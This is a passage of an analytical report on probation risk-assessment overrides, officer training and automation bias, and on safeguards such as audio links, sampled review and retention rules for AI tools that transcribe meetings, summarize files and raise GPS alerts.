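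Overrides also affect some groups more than others. White people made up 35 percent of the federal sample but 44 percent of those with discretionary overrides, while Hispanic people made up 24 percent of the sample and 19 percent of those with overrides. Orton and colleagues found that override use in Ontario varied by race, gender and type of offense. The groups also differ in their records and needs, so these differences don't prove bias, but they are harder to defend when overrides don't improve the forecast.

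### Overrides that aren't forecasts

Arguments for allowing overrides usually start with facts that a tool can't take into account. McCafferty mentions a history of abuse by parents, or how a young person behaves with officials. Orton and colleagues give the example of a woman with a high score who is physically incapacitated, which is similar to Meehl's broken-leg example. These are arguments that overrides can improve prediction, but the studies suggest that officers' overrides usually don't.

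Another defense of overrides is that officers often use them for purposes other than predicting an arrest. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2023) examined the circumstances that led to overrides among 15,744 people in Quebec. Overrides were rare and clustered in a few combinations of circumstances. The paper concludes that practitioners use them when they see a gap between predicting a person's risk and managing it. If that is right, it is a mistake to judge every override by its AUC, which measures only how well it predicts reoffending.

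An officer may worry more about a small chance of a serious assault than about a large chance of shoplifting. The 2016 federal article allows a partial test of whether this concern guided overrides, because it also counted arrests for violence. Among people who scored low, 0.6 percent were arrested for violence within a year, whether or not officers had raised them to high. In the raised group, that amounts to about eight people. Among people who scored moderate, the rate was 5.3 percent in both groups. Among low/moderate scorers, it was 2.7 percent for those raised to high and 2.2 percent for those who weren't, a difference that could easily be chance. Officers don't seem to have been picking out people who were especially likely to be violent, though the comparison is coarse.

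Sexual reoffending is the only outcome for which overrides have shown even a slight sign of predicting better than the score. *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), the master's thesis behind the Ontario article, compared risk levels before and after overrides for people with violent and sexual offenses. The original levels were significantly better at predicting general, violent and nonviolent reoffending. The final levels were slightly better at predicting sexual reoffending, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak support for placing a whole group at the top level. These results fit the idea that officers respond to a particular danger and lose some accuracy in predicting other reoffending.

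A related argument was that general tools don't work for people convicted of sex offenses. Cohen and colleagues cite later research that found the PCRA did predict general and violent reoffending in this group, and that many people in the group had lower arrest rates than others under federal supervision. *Validation and examination of the Ohio Youth Assessment System*, a study of 3,235 young people, found that Ohio's general tool worked better for those with sex offenses than for the others, and that it also predicted sexual reoffending. The federal courts have since changed their policy so that officers finish a thorough background investigation before assigning a supervision level to someone convicted of a sex offense.

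In the 2016 study, the probation office paid for treatment for 81 percent of low-risk people with a sex-offense override, 23 percent of those with a discretionary override, and 10 percent of those with no override. The override may have helped people get treatment, or officers may have used it for people who were going to get treatment anyway. Either way, a need for treatment doesn't by itself justify a higher supervision level, because an officer can refer someone to a counselor without tripling the number of contacts.

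When a judge orders location monitoring, the officer has a legal duty to check the alerts whatever the person's score. A higher supervision level may accurately describe the work involved, but the next officer or judge who reads the file may take it to mean that the person is more dangerous.

Testing federal overrides against arrests is still fair, because federal policy reserves them for cases where the PCRA has misjudged the risk, and most of them fail that test. The defense that overrides serve purposes other than prediction is more convincing for an agency that openly allows such purposes, as San Luis Obispo County does, provided that it records the purpose of each override. The file could hold the forecast and the supervision level separately, so that officers could routinely write "low/moderate risk, high supervision because of GPS order."

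### An experiment with approved requests

The existing studies compare people whose level an officer raised with people whose level nobody wanted to raise. They don't include people for whom an officer requested a higher level but who stayed at the level the score assigned. An agency could create that group by lottery. The officer would request an override and give a reason, the supervisor would approve or refuse it as usual, and software would then randomly select half of the approved requests to take effect. The lottery would exclude requests based on credible threats or court orders.

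The invented rates below are for people who score low/moderate. They show two situations that today's studies can't tell apart.

| Group | Officers see real risk, and supervision removes it | Officers see nothing extra, and supervision has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 19% arrested | 19% arrested |
| Approved request, level stays the same | 28% arrested | 19% arrested |
| Approved request, level raised | 19% arrested | 19% arrested |

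Current data contain only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both situations, so the middle row is needed to tell the situations apart. Comparing it with the top row shows whether officers recognize risk that the score misses, and comparing it with the bottom row shows whether raising the level helps.

A trial would need about 350 people in each group to detect a difference as large as 19 versus 28 percent. The federal system approves roughly 2,700 discretionary overrides a year, so it could probably enroll enough people within a year, even after excluding the dangerous cases. Detecting a difference of four percentage points would take about 1,600 people in each group. Researchers would also need to count officers' contacts with each person, because an officer whose override is turned down in the random draw may supervise the person more closely anyway. They would need to count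 returns to prison for technical violations too, because people in prison have little chance of being rearrested.

The request form should ask whether the officer expects more crime of any kind, a small chance of a serious crime, a need for treatment, or extra court-ordered work. Researchers could then judge each override by its purpose. Predictions of serious crime would be the hardest to test. If 0.6 percent of low-risk people have a violent arrest in a year, showing that officers can identify a group with twice that rate would take about 3,900 people in each comparison group, so several agencies would have to pool their cases or follow people for much longer.

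Some agencies will refuse to assign supervision levels at random. They could instead use differences between supervisors, some of whom approve nearly every override request while others turn many down. If officers' requests reach supervisors more or less by rota, similar people will end up at different supervision levels for reasons unrelated to their risk. This method works only if the agency keeps the refused requests.

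Researchers could also compare people with the same PCRA scores who started supervision before and after the federal sex-offense policy changed. If far fewer people in the later group are placed at the highest supervision level and the group's arrest rate is no higher, closer supervision does not explain the earlier group's low rate.

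## Whether training changes how officers use the tools

Agencies often respond to inconsistent scores or weak overrides by training officers. Paul's officer needs to know how to score his motivation item, how to use the result when she plans his supervision, and when to suspect that the result is wrong. Training can teach one of these without teaching another. Learning the first two may even make the third harder, because an officer who has learned to score carefully and follow the score has good reason to trust it.

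### Scoring the items correctly

A study from Ohio offers some evidence that training improves scoring. Lowenkamp, Latessa and Holsinger, who carried it out with A. W. Flores, describe it in the National Institute of Corrections' *Topics in Community Corrections* (2004). The study covered 2,030 people in nine residential facilities, whom staff had assessed with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a 54-item tool from the same family as San Luis Obispo County's. The researchers measured how strongly the scores correlated with later incarceration, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

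| Facilities | Correlation | Range across facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Formal training | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| No formal training | 0.08 | -0.02 to 0.18 |
| Three or more years' use of the tool | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.30 |
| Less than three years' use | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.20 |

If between 30 and 50 percent of these people were later incarcerated, a correlation of 0.08 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55, which is barely better than guessing, and a correlation of 0.21 corresponds to about 0.62. But the researchers didn't assign training at random, and with only nine facilities, one badly run facility could account for much of the gap. The best untrained facility did slightly better than the worst trained one. Experience made nearly as much difference as training, and the article doesn't separate their effects.

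Good training should also lead different officers to score the same person alike. Lowenkamp, Holsinger and colleagues, in *Assessing the Inter-rater Agreement of the Level of Service Inventory Revised*, tested 167 corrections staff at the end of a three-day course. Each scored the same man from a written description. They agreed on the average item about 91 percent of the time, and 86 percent put him at the same risk level. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell how much of this agreement came from the course. The staff also didn't have to get the facts from an interview and the records, which is the hardest part of the job.

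These staff mostly disagreed about how to score an item when a fact was missing, which a one-sentence rule in a scoring guide could settle. On the item about whether the man relied on social assistance, 57 percent marked that they had too little information, 23 percent scored it as no risk factor, 7 percent scored it as a risk factor, and the rest left it blank. The split was similar on whether he had a criminal relative or partner.

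In Oleson and colleagues' federal exercise, far more officers reached the correct PCRA level after training than had chosen it unaided the day before. The officers had taken an eight-hour online course beforehand and practiced on several scenarios. The improvement reflects the tool and the training together, since nobody used the PCRA untrained. The man in the case scored 6, the lowest score in the low/moderate band, so an officer who missed a single point would have rated him low risk.

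### Using the result in supervision

Researchers in Canada tested a more ambitious kind of training in a randomized trial. Public Safety Canada's *The Strategic Training Initiative in Community Supervision* (2010) gives the full results, which James Bonta and colleagues published in a journal the following year. Eighty probation officers in three provinces volunteered, and the researchers randomly assigned 51 to the training, known as STICS, and 29 to a control group. STICS began with three days on the risk-need-responsivity model and on techniques for changing attitudes that support crime. Officers then recorded sessions with their clients, and coders noted the topics discussed in each five-minute segment.

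| Topic | Share of segments, trained officers | Share of segments, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Any need linked to offending | 61% | 45% |
| Attitudes that support crime | 13% | 2% |
| Substance abuse | 24% | 23% |
| Work or education | 16% | 26% |
| Conditions of probation | 12% | 24% |

Coders counted attitudes for every client, but they counted other needs only if the client's own risk assessment had identified them. The table therefore gives some idea of whether officers acted on the assessments. The two groups were almost identical on substance abuse, and the trained officers did less on work and education. The training clearly persuaded officers to talk about attitudes, but it is less clear that it made them follow each person's assessment more closely.

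Within two years, courts had reconvicted 25.3 percent of the trained officers' clients and 40.5 percent of the control group's. That would be a large effect, but the comparison included just 112 clients, and a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten if the training had no effect. CrimeSolutions also reviewed a 2019 replication in Alberta with 27 officers. The trained officers again showed better skills, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often officers discussed clients' needs or in reconvictions.

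*A system-wide implementation and evaluation of the Strategic Training Initiative* found a two-year reconviction rate of 43.0 percent among trained officers' clients, compared with 61.4 percent among people supervised before the training. Changes in policing, the courts or the mix of clients could explain part of that difference. The training, known as STICS, may well reduce reoffending, but the randomized trials were too small to establish that it does.

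Research on juvenile probation looks more directly at decisions. Palo Alto University's *Risk Assessment Protocol Crucial to Success of Juvenile Probationers* summarizes a 2016 study in which Gina Vincent and colleagues examined six offices that introduced a risk tool. Some offices chose the youth version of the Level of Service tool, and others chose the SAVRY, which uses structured professional judgment. Officers learned the tool, the risk-need-responsivity model and their office's new policies. The researchers compared 1,694 matched young people from before and after the change.

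Afterward, supervision was less intensive in nearly every office where the researchers could measure it. In most offices, high-risk young people received one to three more services than low-risk ones. Reoffending didn't rise in any office and fell significantly in one. The results depended on how well an office introduced its tool, not on which tool it chose, so the choice between a formula and structured judgment seems to have mattered less here than introducing either one well.

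*Studying Drivers of Risk and Needs Assessment Instrument Implementation in Juvenile Justice*, by Vincent, Sullivan and colleagues, found no change in one office. Its officers completed the assessment only after the judge had decided the case, including the level of supervision, so training could not have affected that decision. In the other offices, the tool, the training and the policies were introduced at the same time, so the study can't show how much the training contributed.

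### After the course ends

The STICS researchers did not expect a three-day course to be enough, so they added monthly meetings, feedback on recorded sessions and a refresher after about a year. To see which effects lasted, they examined sessions that 23 officers had recorded at least nine months after the course, and compared the 10 officers who took part most in this coaching with the 13 who took part less.

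The most active officers averaged 3.7 out of a possible 28 for techniques that challenge a client's thinking. The less active officers averaged 0.7, and the control group scored almost zero. The less active officers did keep some of what they had learned, discussing attitudes in about 10 percent of segments, compared with 23 percent for the active group. Officers chose how much coaching to take, so the active group may have been keener. Even the active group's score was low, which suggests that these techniques are hard to learn or that officers seldom find room for them. Other research has put trained officers' use of their new skills as low as 44 percent, according to *Core Correctional Practices in Community Supervision* (2021).

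Vincent, Drawbridge and Perrault (2021), in *Long-Term Impact and Cost-Effectiveness of Risk-Needs Assessment*, returned to five of the juvenile offices after seven years and found that all five still used their tools. But officers answered only 61 to 65 percent of questions correctly on tests about the tools and the model behind them. New officers did as well as experienced ones on the questions about the model. Asked an open-ended question about how they set supervision levels, 84 percent of officers mentioned the tool, but only about 20 percent mentioned it directly when asked about violations. However, every office had a response grid that included the risk level, so some officers may have used the score without thinking of that as using the tool.

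The Pennsylvania offices ran refresher training twice a year, and the best of them also checked completed assessments. Most measures of how they used the tool held steady or improved. In one Louisiana office, the share of young people assessed fell from 83 to 75 percent, and officers rated only two of them high risk. Administrators there agreed that checks had become lax. But Louisiana's offices also had fewer resources and new judges who left less time for assessments, so refresher training alone can't explain Pennsylvania's better results. Reoffending fell significantly in the Louisiana office with lax checks, perhaps because a new referral center kept many young people out of court.

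One of the strongest Pennsylvania offices made adherence part of officers' performance reviews. This probably helps keep a practice going, but it could also teach officers not to question a score if "adherence" comes to mean agreeing with it.

### Noticing a wrong score

Researchers tested the LSI-R trainees on agreement, the STICS officers on their sessions with clients, and the juvenile officers on how closely their decisions followed risk. None of these measures shows whether an officer would notice a wrong score. In the federal exercise, the PCRA's answer counted as correct, so an officer with perfect results would reproduce any mistake in its formula.

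These studies therefore provide no direct evidence that training protects probation officers against automation bias, even though the EU's literacy duty and the Council on Criminal Justice's framework rely on training. The research from other fields that Green cites gives only modest reason to think it does. Training can also make automation bias worse, as the Dutch podcast that compared officers' judgment to a coin toss probably did.

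A course designed for this purpose could give each officer 20 closed files with completed scores. Fifteen would be sound, and each of the other five would contain one planted problem:

- another man's arrest in the record, as in Paul's file;
- an item that someone scored against the manual;
- a total that doesn't match the answers;
- missing information that someone entered as "no";
- a credible threat that the tool doesn't measure.

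After each file, the officer would learn what she had missed or wrongly questioned. Both kinds of error matter, as the table shows with two hypothetical officers. The lower half gives their results if 20 of every 1,000 real scores have a problem and the officers perform as they did on the course.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted problems caught, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Sound scores questioned, out of 15 | 1 | 9 |
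| Real problems caught per 1,000 assessments | 16 | 20 |
| Sound scores questioned per 1,000 assessments | About 65 | 588 |

Officer B catches every error, but she also questions most of the scores she sees. Even Officer A would raise about four false alarms for each real error. That rate is acceptable if questioning a score means spending five minutes with the arrest record, but not if it means overriding the score, so the course should teach officers to check a score before changing it. Officers will probably become less alert over time because real errors are much rarer than planted ones, and a monthly practice file could help them stay alert.

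Officers also need feedback on how their judgments turned out. They see what happens to their own clients, but are likely to remember the dramatic cases. Statistics for each officer wouldn't help much because, at the federal rate of 15 percent, an officer who makes five discretionary overrides a year would expect fewer than one of those people to be arrested within two years. An agency could instead pool the results for a whole office, or use closed files whose outcomes it already knows.

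The last part of the course would cover people whose risk the tool predicts less accurately. Trainers should start with the agency's own validation results, which may show that forecasts run too high for one group or that another group was too small to test. They should also list the important facts that the tool leaves out. For instance, a man who recently moved from abroad may have a low score only because the local database has none of his earlier arrests. An officer who knows this has a specific reason to look further, which is more useful than a general warning that the tool can be wrong.

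### Training without time

If the monthly STICS meetings last half a day, as CrimeSolutions describes, an officer spends about ten working days on the training, meetings and refresher in the first year, or roughly 5 percent of her working time. If the agency used those days to reduce caseloads instead, an officer with 60 clients would have about 57, so dropping the training would do little for an overloaded officer.

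She would still need time to use what she had learned. An LSI-R interview alone takes 35 to 45 minutes, before she has looked at any records. Spending ten more minutes on the arrest record in each of 50 assessments a year would take about eight hours, or as long as a one-day course. An agency that can provide only the course or the extra time should probably choose the time, because an officer has to open Paul's record to notice the wrong arrest and may notice it even without training.

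The Canadian trial shows how easily workload can interfere. Of the 80 volunteers, 28 submitted no recordings after the training stage. Ten had reasons such as a job change or leave, while the other 18 gave reasons such as too little time, too much work or clients who refused. The dropout rate was about 35 percent in both groups, so the burden seems to have come more from the recordings and paperwork than from the course. Coaching that depends on recorded sessions could have the same problem, especially among officers who didn't volunteer.

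### Testing whether training protects judgment

An agency could randomly assign officers to a scoring course, the same course with planted errors, or the planted-error course followed by monthly coaching. It should test them a year later on new closed files, with no more time than they normally get. An exam on the last afternoon of the course would measure only what they remembered that day.

The training works if officers catch more wrong scores without rejecting more sound ones. Suppose officers who took only the scoring course catch 40 percent of wrong scores, and those who also practiced on planted errors catch 60 percent. Detecting that difference would take about 100 decisions on wrong scores in each group. If each officer reviews four files with wrong scores, each group would need at least 25 officers, and probably closer to 40 because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each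 other. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the skill lasts without coaching.

Officers may still behave differently with real cases than in training. An agency could check by having a second officer rescore a random sample of finished assessments from the original records and count the mistakes the first officer let through. If officers trained on planted errors let through fewer mistakes than colleagues with similar caseloads, the skill has carried over to their daily work.

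## Safeguards for tools that write notes, summarize files and raise alerts

A second officer who rescores Paul from the original records has to trust that those records are right, but software now writes part of them. Agencies use AI tools to transcribe meetings, draft case notes and summarize long files, and their safeguards for risk scores don't easily carry over to these tools.

When the PCRA rates Paul moderate, his officer accepts or rejects one rating, and the agency can count how often officers reject ratings. A note drafted by software might contain 40 statements. The officer may keep 38, correct one and overlook one, which leaves no single override to count. Software could log her edits, but an edit may fix a spelling mistake or remove something Paul never said, so the number of edits is a poor measure of how well she checked the note. An auditor can't recompute the note either,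 because it has no published formula and a second run on the same recording may produce different wording.

The tools can invent a detail, which researchers call a hallucination, or leave one out. Omissions are harder for the officer to notice because she has to remember what is missing, whereas an invented detail is on the page. Either error can distort a later score. If a note wrongly records that Paul lost his job, the next officer will mark him unemployed and add a point to his score.

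### How a wrong sentence reaches a hearing

Suppose that in month five Paul tells his officer that a cousin keeps offering him pain pills and that he has turned them down. A passing truck drowns out the part about turning them down, and the transcription tool fills the gap with plausible words.

| Stage | What enters the record | Who could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, month five | "He keeps offering me pills and I took a couple" | The officer, who heard Paul say the opposite |
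| Case note, that evening | "Paul disclosed misusing prescription pills" | The officer, if she reads the draft closely |
| File summary for a new officer, month seven | "Ongoing drug use, including pills" | The new officer, if he asks Paul or plays the recording |
| Violation report, month eight | Paul's unreported move, a positive cannabis test and "admitted pill misuse" | A supervisor, if she asks for the source of the admission |
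| Revocation hearing, month nine | An admission in a signed official note | Paul, who denies saying it |

By the hearing, four documents contain the same claim about the pills. A judge might take that as corroboration, although all four depend on the same second of bad audio. The first officer could testify, but after four months and hundreds of other meetings she would probably rely on her own note. Paul's denial won't help much, since someone who had made the admission might deny it too. A judge can also revoke probation on weaker proof than a conviction requires.

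An omission can do similar damage. If Paul explains that his employer moved his shift to the hour of his drug test, and the summary leaves this out, the violation report will describe a missed test with no excuse.

*Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found an AI summary of a real social work case that attributed suicidal thoughts to someone who had expressed none. The article quotes a blog post by Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE, which explains that such errors can arise when tools use a language model to fill in poor audio or long silences. This makes plausible text more likely, but also fabrication. Handovers to new officers are another risk. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on police use of language models at which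 a participant warned that an error in a handover summary would persist.

Searching the file is safer than summarizing it because the officer reads the original notes rather than a paraphrase. The probation case management system in England and Wales has an AI search function that finds relevant notes even when their wording differs from the search terms, though it can miss some.

### Justice Transcribe and the 450,000 hours

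Justice Transcribe, which the Ministry of Justice developed in-house, transcribes and summarizes supervision meetings in England and Wales. The Ministry piloted it in 2025 and gave it to all probation officers in February and March 2026. Officers had used it for 150,000 meetings by mid-February, according to the Ministry's *Justice transcribe report* (2026), and for more than 1.5 million by September 14, according to its *AI Action Plan Explorer*.

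*Productivity improvement* (2026) is a case study of the tool by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. It covers the project's governance, testing, rollout and evaluation, and offers them as a practical example for other public bodies. Scottish Legal News' summary, *England*, gives the case study's headline estimate that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year, and lists benefits that staff reported, including less time spent on notes and better records.

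The 450,000 hours are a forecast. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), published in June, explains that the figure is modeled from assumptions about how many officers will use the tool, how many meetings they will hold and how much time each use will save. The Ministry doesn't publish the values it used, but its separate estimate of time saved so far assumes ten minutes a meeting. At that rate, saving 450,000 hours would take 2.7 million meetings a year. Officers summarized about 700,000 meetings between early June and mid-September, or roughly 2.5 million a year, so the volume is realistic.

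The ten-minute figure is less certain. In its August release, the Ministry of Justice describes it as a broad operational assumption that ignores differences in summary quality. If the assumption leaves out four minutes of proper checking, the annual saving would fall to 270,000 hours. Claims about the reduction in note-taking time also vary. An early ministry results page put it at 75 percent, while *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, cites 50 percent.

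There is much less public evidence about the tool's accuracy. Officers gave it an average of 4.7 stars out of 5 in 63,000 voluntary reviews, which the Ministry warns may not represent all users. An officer could also give five stars to a summary containing an invented admission if they didn't notice the error. Neither the June nor the August release includes an error rate, and the Ministry's explorer still lists the tool's entry under the government's algorithmic transparency standard as "pending".

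The tool's notes should be compared with those officers write themselves, which also contain mistakes. One officer quoted on the Ministry's early results page had ten appointments in a day and, for the first time, finished every note before leaving, at 8 p.m. Notes finished the same day may well be more accurate than notes written from memory the next morning. But this officer was checking ten drafts at the end of a very long day, when errors may be easier to miss. The Ministry could learn which effect is larger by having someone check both kinds of note against a few hundred recordings.

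The Ministry of Justice has announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe can meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts. Good results would be reassuring about the tool's transcripts but not about its summaries, which are all that most later readers of a probation file will see. The Ministry is also piloting a version that drafts interview notes for pre-sentence reports, where an error could affect the sentence.

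### Recidiviz's staged rollout

Recidiviz, a US nonprofit that builds software for corrections agencies, has published more about how it checks drafts. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) gives the developer's own account of four phases for a tool that transcribes meetings and organizes the important information.

| Phase | Officers giving feedback | Drafts that Recidiviz staff review | Most meetings per week |
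|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | All, within two business days | 20 |
| 2 | Up to 5 | All, alongside an automated check | 50 |
| 3 | Up to 10, with full caseloads | 10 percent, including all flagged drafts | 200 |
| 4 | Up to 20 | A sample, with automated checks on every draft | No limit |

The automated check is a second AI system that Recidiviz trains and tests using its reviewers' ratings. Reviewers label a draft "BAD" if it could lead to the wrong official response. Inagaki's example is a note that records drug use the client denied, which is almost exactly what happened to Paul. "PARTIAL" covers significant mistakes that cause hassle but no serious harm, such as assigning a task to the wrong person. The tool moves to the next phase only when the rates of both fall below set limits, which get stricter over time. A sustained rise in errors sends it back a phase.

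Sorting errors by their consequences improves on counting them, but the early phases are too small to measure rare errors. If one draft in 500 is BAD, a week at phase 2's maximum of 50 meetings has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. Even over ten such weeks, the chance of seeing none is more than a third. Reviewers can find common faults in the early phases, but most evidence about rare ones will have to come after release.

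Inagaki calls BAD drafts rare but publishes neither the error rates nor the limits. It is also unclear from the account whether reviewers listen to the recordings. If they compare drafts only with transcripts, they would miss Paul's invented admission, because the transcript contains it too.

An agency that decides against such a tool may still face the risk. Inagaki reports that many officers already use general-purpose AI for their notes. Probably nobody reviews a sample of those notes.

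### What would have protected Paul?

The main proposals are to have officers sign off, link each statement to the recording, check sampled drafts against audio, limit how agencies use drafts, and keep the original. Only the checks against audio have produced published error figures, and those figures come from courts.

Sign-off is the cheapest safeguard to introduce. In the pre-sentence pilot, practitioners review and refine each draft. Ogbonna and colleagues call human oversight "a fragile safeguard" that depends on workload and the design of the system, and the experiments in which people accepted an AI's wrong answer are also reason for caution. Unlike the people in those experiments, Paul's officer can check the draft against her own memory of the meeting. That memory fades quickly, so she should sign the same day, and a colleague who missed the meeting shouldn't sign for her. She could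 also type the two or three most important points before the draft appears. If she had typed "turned down cousin's pills", she would easily see that the draft contradicted it.

McClory-Tiarks and colleagues point out that careful checking can add to an officer's workload. They also question whether automatic notes improve relationships, since taking notes by hand may be part of how an officer engages with someone.

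Links make checking faster. If the sentence about pills linked to that moment in the recording, Paul's officer or lawyer could listen to it in ten seconds. The link must lead to the audio, because the transcript would contain the same mistake. At the police workshop, participants testing video summaries strongly preferred time-stamped bullet points to polished narratives, partly because people read extra meaning into a story. This is evidence of what users like, but showing that they catch more errors with bullet points would take a test with planted errors. Links also don't help readers notice what the tool left out.

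Sampling can find both kinds of error if the reviewer listens to the recording and lists the important points before reading the draft. Ireland's Courts Service did a simpler check on transcripts from a system for searching court recordings. According to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026), staff manually checked more than 30,000 words and found 585 errors. The Courts Service reported a word error rate of 2.2 percent, although those figures give a rate just under 2 percent. Poor audio caused more trouble than regional accents.

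The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. At 2.2 percent, the transcript of a half-hour meeting of 4,500 words would contain about 100 errors. Most would be harmless, but changing "I haven't used" to "I have used" counts as one error, just as mishearing an "um" does. Ogbonna and colleagues therefore recommend that experts review how serious the errors are. The rate also covers only transcription, so a summary of a perfect transcript could still leave out Paul's shift change.

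A serious sampling program would take relatively little staff time. If one summary in 1,000 contained a harmful fabrication, Justice Transcribe would produce about 2,500 such summaries a year at its recent rate of use. A reviewer who checked 3,000 randomly chosen meetings would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At 45 minutes per meeting, the review would take 2,250 hours, or half of one percent of the time the Ministry hopes to save.

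Limits on use are harder to design. An agency can easily forbid a tool to recommend revocation, but that would not have helped Paul, because the officer wrote the recommendation herself and the tool supplied a false fact. If the agency banned AI-drafted notes from recommendations, officers would have to write a second set by hand. A narrower rule might work better, under which nobody may cite a person's statement in a violation report without listening to the recording. Irish court users receive similar advice, to check AI output against the original audio before relying on it. Few meetings lead to a violation report, so the rule would take little time to follow. It would also have stopped the error about the pills before the hearing.

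That rule works only if the recording still exists. Lefley warns that some transcription tools for social workers routinely delete audio within 30 days, so a parent who tells a family court that they never made a statement in the notes cannot prove it. In Paul's case, the hearing came four months after the meeting. People could also falsely dispute accurate notes, knowing that nobody can check.

Agencies have little need to delete recordings to save storage space. Compressed speech takes up about 7 megabytes per half hour, so 1.5 million half-hour meetings would fit in roughly 11 terabytes, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold. Privacy is a stronger reason to delete them, because they contain people's accounts of their health, families and addictions, and some people will say less if they know that the agency keeps the recordings for years. Keeping the audio until supervision ends, or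 longer if someone has cited it in a dispute, seems a reasonable compromise, with access allowed only for checking the record.

The agency should also keep the tool's first draft, so that an auditor can see whether a mistake came from the tool or a later edit. However, McClory-Tiarks and colleagues report that when police in Hertfordshire tested AI-drafted witness statements, officers saved time but disclosure staff and prosecutors had more work, because they had to disclose every version.

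The Council on Criminal Justice has applied its March 2026 framework to software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. This is one of three hypothetical examples in *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026). The other two cover general-purpose AI used by public defenders and classification tools used in state corrections. The police example is close to probation notes because an officer signs a draft about an event she witnessed. It is meant to guide an agency's reasoning about such a tool, so it doesn't provide the missing error rates.

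### Alerts that lead to no action

Alerts notify officers of events that may need a response, but usually the right response is to do nothing. Suppose the court has ordered Paul to wear a GPS tag and stay away from the street where his former coworker lives. The monitoring software sends an alert according to a rule called the threshold. The invented figures below compare two thresholds for an office that monitors several hundred people, ten of whom actually enter a forbidden area in a given week.

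| Threshold | Alerts a week | Real entries caught | False alarms | Review time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single location reading inside the area | 310 | 10 | 300 | 52 hours |
| At least three minutes inside the area | 48 | 8 | 40 | 8 hours |

With the sensitive threshold, an officer who closed every alert unread would be right 97 percent of the time, and after a few months of false alarms she might start doing so. The other threshold leaves her time to read each alert but misses two short visits, and two minutes is long enough to push a threatening letter through a door. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes a decision about risk that the reviewing officer can't correct, because she never sees visits that don't trigger an alert. The agency should choose the threshold openly and test it, for instance by having a staff member wear a tag and walk into the area for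 two minutes.

Even an accurate alert may be weak evidence of wrongdoing. In England and Wales, software compares the locations of people tagged for offenses such as theft and burglary with the locations of recorded crimes, and staff review the matches before preparing evidence for the police. A tagged person who lives above a busy shopping street will match many thefts he had nothing to do with. In a separate service for online check-ins, software compares a person's video with a photo on file and a practitioner verifies the result, but this sign-off has the same weaknesses as any other.

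Officers usually record little when they decide that an alert needs no response. In "Alert Reviewed. No Action", in the December issue of the Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly* (2026), Stephanie Fleming and Janna Broaddus argue that records should capture the reasoning behind a decision as well as its outcome. Suppose Paul's tag triggers an alert on a Tuesday morning. One officer opens the map, sees that Paul's bus crossed the edge of the area for 40 seconds, and closes the alert. Another closes it without looking. Both leave the entry "reviewed, no action", so a supervisor can't tell which of them checked the map, just as the Dutch services couldn't tell which officers had thought about an OxRec score.

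An officer could write "On the bus to work, 40 seconds, same route as last week" in perhaps 30 seconds. The next officer would then know that the pattern has an innocent explanation, and the note might prompt someone to redraw the area. It would also protect the first officer if Paul later hurt his coworker and an inquiry asked why she had ignored the alert. But at 310 alerts a week, writing these notes would take more than two and a half hours, and officers would soon be pasting in the same one. An agency should therefore reduce false alarms before it asks officers to explain why they dismissed an alert.

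The record should also include the hours when the tag was working, because a month without alerts could mean that Paul stayed away from the street or that his tag had a flat battery and nobody noticed. *Watchdog sounds alarm on MoJ's tagging ambitions* (Dunton, 2026) reports the National Audit Office's warning that thousands of the roughly 29,000 people on tags as an alternative to custody may not be "actively monitored". The Ministry of Justice expects to tag up to 22,000 more people a year from 2027.
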